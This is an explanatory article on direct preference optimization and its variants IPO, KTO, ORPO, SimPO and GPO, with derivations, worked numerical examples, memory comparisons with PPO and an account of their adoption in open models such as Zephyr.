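# Variants of direct preference optimization and their limited use by frontier AI developers

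## How a model learns from preferences, with and without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked one answer as better. Six researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher. DPO aims at the same optimum with one formula and an ordinary supervised training run. Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants of the formula. Meanwhile, the companies that train the most capable models have moved towards reinforcement learning on freshly generated answers, often with rewards that a program can check.

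### From predicting text to ranking answers

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. All the training that follows pretraining, and that turns such a predictor into an assistant, reasoner or agent, is called post-training.

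Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote the example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers.

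Imitation requires somebody to write every good answer, which limits it in practice. Judging which of two existing answers is better is often easier, so the next stage uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "wins" and "loses"). For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and every ranking can be split into pairs.

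A set of pairs contains no scores, only verdicts. The usual bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, here the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_i = r(x,y_i)$$

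The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

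### The reward model and the objective of RLHF

In classic RLHF, developers use the pairs to train a reward model. This is normally a copy of a language model whose last layer they have replaced, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and answer instead of a next token. Training adjusts it until its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which means minimizing

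$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. The language model then has to learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy, written $\pi$, so that $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability with which it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The RLHF objective is

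$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the policy produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

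Without the penalty, the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes. A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) describes preventing this as one function of the penalty. The second is to keep the policy's answers varied, so that training does not settle too early on a single kind of response.

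### Why PPO was hard for open research groups

Ordinary training cannot maximize this objective directly, because the reward depends on a whole answer that the model samples token by token, and one cannot differentiate through the sampling. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning, and in early RLHF the algorithm was almost always proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017.

In each round of PPO, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The reference model computes the probability it assigns to the same answers, which is used to calculate the KL penalty. A fourth model, called the critic or value model, estimates the expected reward, so that the update can favour answers that did better than expected over answers that scored well only because their prompts were easy. Training then updates the policy and the critic. PPO also caps how much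 each update can gain from changing an answer's probability, so there is little incentive to change the policy much on a single batch.

The four models need a lot of memory. According to *HybridFlow* (2024), a paper on software for RLHF, the reward and reference models need only their weights in memory, while the policy and the critic also need gradients and the optimizer's running statistics because both are learning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures of about 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. At those rates, PPO takes 40 bytes per parameter, or 280 gigabytes when each model has 7 billion parameters. DPO, with one model in training and one frozen, takes 20 bytes per parameter, or 140 gigabytes.

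In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) estimated that PPO needs about 220 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model when processing one example at a time. This is of a similar order of magnitude to the survey's total, but the two measure different things because only the Microsoft figure includes the intermediate results of the computation. Both far exceed the memory of a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor of the time. Santacroce and colleagues put PPO's memory needs at more than three times those of SFT and did not run the full version of PPO because of its cost.

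The same Microsoft group solved the memory problem by training only a small set of added weights, which let PPO fit on 80-gigabyte processors. But on one of their four datasets, questions and answers from StackExchange, the models often learned to repeat their answers, and GPT-4 judged them slightly worse after PPO than after SFT alone.

In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance reported that PPO was sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before a run, and that it often failed repeatedly before it succeeded. Every failed run on a large model cost money, and little public code was available to copy, so they released their own implementation. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most of the openly available "aligned" models had been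 through SFT only.

### Offline, online and on-policy

Much of the compute PPO uses goes to generating answers during the run. PPO is a form of online training, in which the current model generates new answers, something scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Offline training uses a dataset fixed before the run begins. Online training does not require people to score answers during the run. In InstructGPT's PPO stage, the reward model scored answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

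Preference data is on-policy if the model in training, or a very recent version of it, produced the answers. An offline dataset can start out on-policy and become off-policy as the model changes. If a developer samples pairs of answers from the SFT model and trains it on them, the pairs match the model well at the first step and less well at every later one. Many public datasets are off-policy from the start because other models wrote the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model mostly on comparisons of outputs from the supervised models, with some from models that had already been through PPO. They note that one can repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons and training indefinitely, using outputs from the current best policy each time.

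The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it doesn't sample answers from the model during training. This accounts for much of its simplicity, but it also means the model never gets feedback on the answers it currently gives.

### Deriving DPO in four steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the RLHF objective above and shows how to optimize it without a separate reward model. The argument requires only logarithms and one fact about the KL divergence.

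**Step 1: find the best policy for a given reward.** Write the KL penalty out as an average, divide by $\beta$ and change the sign, so that the maximization becomes a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

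The expression on the right looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. It is not quite one, because the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

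$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal model then gives the better answer 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, about 52% of the time when $\beta = 10$, and almost always when $\beta = 0.1$.

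Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers that are exactly 20 tokens long.

**Step 2: turn the formula around.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

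If one knows the optimal policy, one can thus read off the reward that it is optimal for, apart from the unknown $Z(x)$.

**Step 3: substitute into Bradley-Terry.** The preference model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

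The sum that was impractical to compute cancels out, and the remaining terms are all probabilities that a language model can compute for a given answer.

**Step 4: fit the policy to the pairs.** Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimal policy and choose its weights $\theta$ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, in which $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer have moved from their values under the reference model:

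$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

This loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward, which explains their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They also prove that an implicit reward of this form can represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry allows, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

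The proof concerns only the optimum and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It does not show what happens when a large model trains for a few hours on tens of thousands of pairs. PPO samples answers that appear in no pair, and the reward model scores them. The DPO loss has no term for such answers, so the policy's behaviour on them is a side effect of what it learns from the pairs.

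### The gradient and the role of beta

The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which training changes the weights. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w \cdot \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $w = \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer. The difference in the brackets pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and decides how hard a pair pushes. It is close to 1 when the model has the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when the model already separates the two answers by a wide margin.

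This weight is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without any such weight. Asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

A worked example shows the quantities together. Suppose that the model and the reference model assign these log-probabilities to the two answers of one pair:

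| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, model | Log-probability, reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected | 40 | −60 | −58 | −2 |

Since the SFT stage, the model has become more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one. The gap between the two differences is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4) = 0.599$, so the model's implicit rewards imply about a 60% chance that the chosen answer wins. The loss is $-\log 0.599 = 0.513$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.40$. At the start of training, when the model and the reference were identical, the margin was 0, the loss 0.693 and the weight 0.5. If the model had drifted by the same amounts in the wrong direction, the loss would be 0.913 and the weight 0.60.

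This calculation doesn't use the token counts. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, whatever its length, and some later variants change that. The loss also depends only on the gap, not on the individual log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen to −44 and that of the rejected one to −64, the gap would still be 4 and the loss still 0.513, although the model would be less likely to give the preferred answer than it was before training.

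With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same log-probabilities give a margin of 2, a loss of 0.127 and a weight of 0.12, so training on this pair is nearly finished. With $\beta = 0.1$, their default elsewhere, the gap would have to grow from 4 to 20 before the weight fell that low. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, as in the original objective, although DPO never computes a KL penalty during training. The weight never reaches zero, so each pair continues to change the model for as long as training continues.

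### What the first experiments found

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure reward and drift exactly. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward instead of a learned one. Both methods have the same objective, so this result means that DPO optimized it better at that scale.

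GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best setting. Human judges comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

The third task, dialogue, has no real comparison with PPO. The group took a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat the untrained base model. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, as picked by a reward model, and found DPO about as good or better. The public model's failure suggests that public PPO models were weak in early 2023. It also weakens the case that DPO beats PPO, because PPO is hard to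 tune and people who have not mastered it are likely to produce a poor baseline. The paper does provide good evidence for the more modest claim that, on small models, DPO gave at least comparable results with far less effort.

### From the paper to the first popular models

Lambert describes a delay after May 2023 before DPO caught on, while researchers worked out which data and settings it needed, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates" (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). The breakthrough model was Zephyr-7B in October 2023, from a team at Hugging Face that included Lambert.

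For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, and first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. For the DPO stage they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by various models and rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. No people labelled the data, and the answers didn't need to come from the model being trained.

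Their peak learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, 40 times lower. DPO may need a lower rate partly because its loss sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. A change of only 0.1 in the log-probability of each token moves the total for a 40-token answer by 4, as much as the gap in the example above. The original paper had already used a low default rate, $10^{-6}$, so the use of low rates was already public knowledge. UltraFeedback, however, appeared only in October 2023, the same month as Zephyr. That timing suggests that a lack of suitable data held DPO back at least as much as the learning rate did, though nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other.

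On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. Llama 2 Chat did slightly better on a second test, AlpacaEval. Zephyr was much weaker in mathematics and coding than the leading commercial models.

The group also tested the recipe's stages separately, with one pass over the data at each stage. SFT alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. A further round of SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered this to 6.19, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 7.00, so the gain came from the contrast between good and worse answers and not from seeing more good ones. DPO without any SFT scored 4.76, because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. The evidence from AlpacaEval is weaker, since DPO's gain there was 0.4 points, well within the reported uncertainty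 of about 1.2. GPT-4 judged both tests and had also rated the training data, a bias that Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge.

These reservations did little to slow the method's spread. A training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, and the team published its code, data and settings. Later that autumn, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO to train Tülu 2, an open model. By 2024, many academic groups that had never managed a stable PPO run were working on preference training.

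## What IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and later variants changed

Much of this work went into DPO's loss function, which fits on one line and can be changed in a few lines of code. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO appeared within about a year of DPO and became standard points of comparison. Each addresses a different complaint about DPO. IPO addresses the fact that DPO's loss never stops widening the gap between two answers, KTO the need for paired answers, ORPO the need for a separate SFT stage, and SimPO the scoring of answers relative to a reference model that isn't needed to run the trained model.

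The worked example from the previous section also works for IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. The chosen answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, up from −42 under the reference model, so $\Delta_w = +2$. The rejected answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60, down from −58, so $\Delta_l = -2$. The gap $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is 4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss is 0.513.

### IPO and near-certain preferences

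*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) identified a weakness of DPO, which is that the KL penalty no longer restrains the model when every rater prefers answer A to answer B. Under Bradley-Terry, A can be certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher, because $\sigma(z)$ approaches 1 without reaching it. If the raters all prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is therefore infinite. The optimal policy scales each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it gives B a probability of zero at every value of $\beta$.

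Preferences can look more certain in a dataset than they are. If 80% of people prefer A and the dataset has only one verdict on the pair, the observed share can be 100%. Even three independent verdicts will all favour A about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF suffers less from this because a reward model never fits its data perfectly and so gives finite scores. DPO removed the reward model and, with it, this accidental protection.

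Their remedy starts from a more general objective, in which $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function of the probability that the policy's answer $y$ beats an answer $y'$ from the source of the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the choice $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives back RLHF and DPO. That function grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to it, while raising one from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, so the same two improvements are worth 0.009 and 0.1. Apart from a constant factor, the matching loss on preference pairs is

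$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO gives the gap a finite target, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. The example pair has a gap of 4 and a loss of $(4-5)^2 = 1.0$, down from 25 at the start of training. A gap of 6 would also give a loss of 1.0, and training would narrow the gap toward 5.

Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with a handful of possible answers and no language model. When there are two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer 100% whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$. DPO also drove the probability of any answer that never won a comparison to zero. Such answers are common in large datasets where most answers appear once. These results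 apply to the optimum, or to runs long enough to get close to it. Real training runs usually stop after one to three passes over the data, which limits the gap between preferred and rejected answers under DPO too.

A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target for every pair, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better. It also keeps one of DPO's weaknesses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from its value under the reference model.

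### KTO and learning from single answers

Preference pairs are expensive to collect. A deployed chatbot can gather many thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but DPO cannot use them because each click rates only one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for this kind of data, with a form taken from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes.

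In prospect theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the losses of DPO and PPO already fit a general form of this kind, which they suggest explains part of their success. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) builds the value function in directly. With $\Delta$ as the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, the loss is

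$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ is the reference point, and $\lambda_y$ is the weight, which is $\lambda_D$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. With $z_0 = 0$ and both weights at 1, the chosen answer in the example has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1 \times 2) = 0.45$. The rejected answer has the same loss because it has moved equally far in the opposite direction.

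The reference point $z_0$ is meant to be the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\Delta$ over the model's own answers. If a crude change to the model makes a good answer more likely, the divergence also rises and the loss hardly improves. Measuring the divergence properly would require sampling from the model, which offline training avoids. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's answer, averages the resulting log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It also requires an extra forward pass, which can be avoided by setting $z_0$ to zero, as they advise when the model has already been through SFT on the same good answers.

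KTO's connection to prospect theory is looser in practice than its name suggests. By default, good and bad examples both have a weight of 1, so there is no loss aversion. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make the good examples count in total for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones, which tends toward the opposite of loss aversion.

KTO's curve does still flatten at both ends, as in the theory. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives little weight to any answer far from the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, a good answer whose log-probability has fallen by 50 gets less than 3% of the weight of one whose log-probability has not changed. The low weight helps if the answer is mislabelled but hurts if it is merely hard to learn, so KTO may underfit complex data.

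To compare KTO with DPO on the same data, researchers usually split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. The split labels the slightly worse of two excellent answers as bad.

### ORPO and preference training in a single stage

The usual DPO recipe has two stages, SFT and then preference training, and the second needs a frozen copy of the model from the first. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) tried to do both during SFT. They first trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and found that the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together. The SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of rejected answers, and learning the general style of the chosen answers makes the rejected ones more likely too.

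Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds such a term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the example, it is $e^{-2} = 0.135$ for the chosen answer and $e^{-1.5} = 0.223$ for the rejected one. The odds are 0.157 and 0.287, their ratio is 0.545, and the preference term is 1.04. The SFT term, averaged over tokens, is 2.0. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for Mistral 7B, which would make the preference term about 5% of the total loss in this example. They consider a small penalty sufficient.

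Using odds also keeps the penalty mild. If the two values of $P$ were 0.6 and 0.4, the log of the plain ratio would be 0.41 and the log of the odds ratio would be 0.81, so the same gap between the answers reduces the loss more when odds are used. The two ratios are much closer when both values are low, as in the example.

ORPO has no reference model to measure drift against, so only the SFT term limits drift. That term trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so they need to be good in themselves, not just better than the rejected ones. Because ORPO has a single stage, it also uses the same dataset for imitation and preference learning, whereas Zephyr's developers could choose a different one for each.

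Other researchers soon abandoned ORPO's single-stage training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) show algebraically in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that ORPO's preference term already contains a term that raises the chosen answer's probability, so the separate SFT term may be redundant. They moved ORPO to a second stage after ordinary SFT and multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient $\beta$.

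### SimPO and the average log-probability per token

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model for a different reason. DPO's implicit reward compares two models, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that training should raise a quantity closer to the one that guides generation. They chose the average log-probability per token, written $a$:

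$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad a_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length because each extra token lowers the total. Without the division, the model has to inflate the probability of the longer answer whenever that answer was preferred. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote long and repetitive text. SimPO also adds a target margin $\gamma$, which sets how far the chosen answer should lead the rejected one. DPO's loss favors a lead but has no such target.

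In the example, the averages are $-40/20 = -2.0$ and $-60/40 = -1.5$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expression inside the logistic function is $-4 + 3 - 0.5 = -1.5$, and the loss is 1.70. Because $\beta$ multiplies an average here and a sum in DPO, a $\beta$ of 2 scales the log-probability of a 20-token answer by the same amount as DPO's 0.1.

The argument from generation has a weakness. When a model samples token by token, the chance that it produces a given answer is the answer's total probability, not its per-token average. The average is commonly used to rank candidates of different lengths, for instance in beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most promising ones.

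Meng and colleagues say that low learning rates and varied data, among other things, keep the model from drifting without a KL term. They measured little drift, but concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. The margin is also one more setting to tune. They chose values from 0.3 to 1.6 across four set-ups, and output got worse when the margin was too large.

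SimPO's savings are modest: it used about 10% less memory and 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO. The memory saving is consistent with the previous section's estimates, in which the frozen reference model takes up a tenth of the memory DPO needs. Meng and colleagues note that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if the software ran the reference model separately from training.

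### Why DPO and SimPO disagree about the same pair

The table compares the five losses on the example pair at the start of training, when the model still equals the reference model, and at the later point.

| Method | What the loss compares | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | The two changes, +2 and −2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | The gap of 4 and its target of 5 | 25 | 1.0 |
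| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$ | Each change and the reference point | 0.50 per answer | 0.45 per answer |
| ORPO, preference term | Odds of 0.157 and 0.287 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Averages of −2.0 and −1.5 | 1.95 | 1.70 |

The losses are on different scales, but DPO, ORPO and SimPO all use the same logistic form, in which a loss of 0.69 corresponds to chance. DPO's loss has fallen below 0.69, while ORPO's and SimPO's are still well above it.

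DPO and SimPO weight this pair differently because DPO compares the model with its reference, while SimPO uses only the model's current probabilities. Under the reference model, the rejected answer had an average log-probability of −1.45 per token and the chosen one −2.10. Training has narrowed this gap from 0.65 to 0.50, which has reduced DPO's gradient weight on the pair to 0.40. SimPO's weight is 0.82 because the rejected answer still has the higher average log-probability.

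DPO's push also weakens before the chosen answer overtakes the rejected one in log-probability per token. If the chosen answer's log-probability kept rising while the rejected answer's stayed fixed, it would have to reach −30 for the two to match per token. The gap would then be 14 and DPO's weight only 0.20. Such pairs are common. When Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the chosen answer had the lower log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the model's implicit reward ranked correctly.

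IPO's loss can reach zero on a pair that the model still ranks in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites IPO's target as the reference model's own log-ratio between the two answers plus a fixed margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, that margin is 5, so if the reference model favours the rejected answer by 16 in log-probability, the loss is at its minimum when the trained model still favours that answer by 11.

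SimPO's ranking isn't necessarily the right one. A long answer can have a high average log-probability because it contains many predictable tokens, whatever its quality. Comparing with a reference model removes much of this effect, since both models assign those tokens high probability. The chosen answer in the example also has a much higher total log-probability, −40 against −60, largely because it is shorter.

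### GPO and the shape of the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several of these losses belong to one family. Six of the seven people behind IPO took part. They treat learning from pairs as binary classification, in which the task is to predict which of two answers won. Statisticians have long had many loss functions for that task. Any of them, written as a function $f$ of the margin, becomes a preference loss once DPO's implicit rewards take the place of the classifier's scores:

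$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

In the example the margin $z = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is 0.4.

| Classification loss | $f(z)$ | Method | Value at $z = 0.4$ | Effect at a large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO | 0.51 | Keeps widening it, ever more weakly |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO | 0.36 | Narrows it again |
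| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | SLiC | 0.60 | None beyond $z = 1$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | None at the time | 0.67 | Keeps widening it, ever more weakly |

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), another 2023 method, originally compared log-probabilities without a reference model and added an SFT term, so generalized preference optimization (GPO) covers only its core. The value for IPO is 0.36 rather than 1.0 because Tang and colleagues scale the loss differently. Their target gap is $1/\beta$, or 10, instead of 5, so the same $\beta$ can set different target gaps in different IPO papers.

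Near a margin of zero, any smooth $f$ in this family is approximately a straight downward slope plus a quadratic term, so the smooth losses behave alike early in training. They differ in their tails, which determine how strongly the loss resists large margins. But $\beta$ also controls that, and Tang and colleagues found that different shapes performed similarly on a summarization task once they had tuned $\beta$ for each. Changing the shape may therefore add little beyond what tuning $\beta$ can achieve. Tang and colleagues also found that these losses generally restrain the model differently from the KL penalty, because they act only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty applies to answers that the model itself produces.

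Some papers claim to unify more methods than their proofs cover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and the online method GRPO as special cases of one objective, but its theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC, the same three that GPO covers. KTO cannot take the theorem's form because it does not depend on the difference between two answers.

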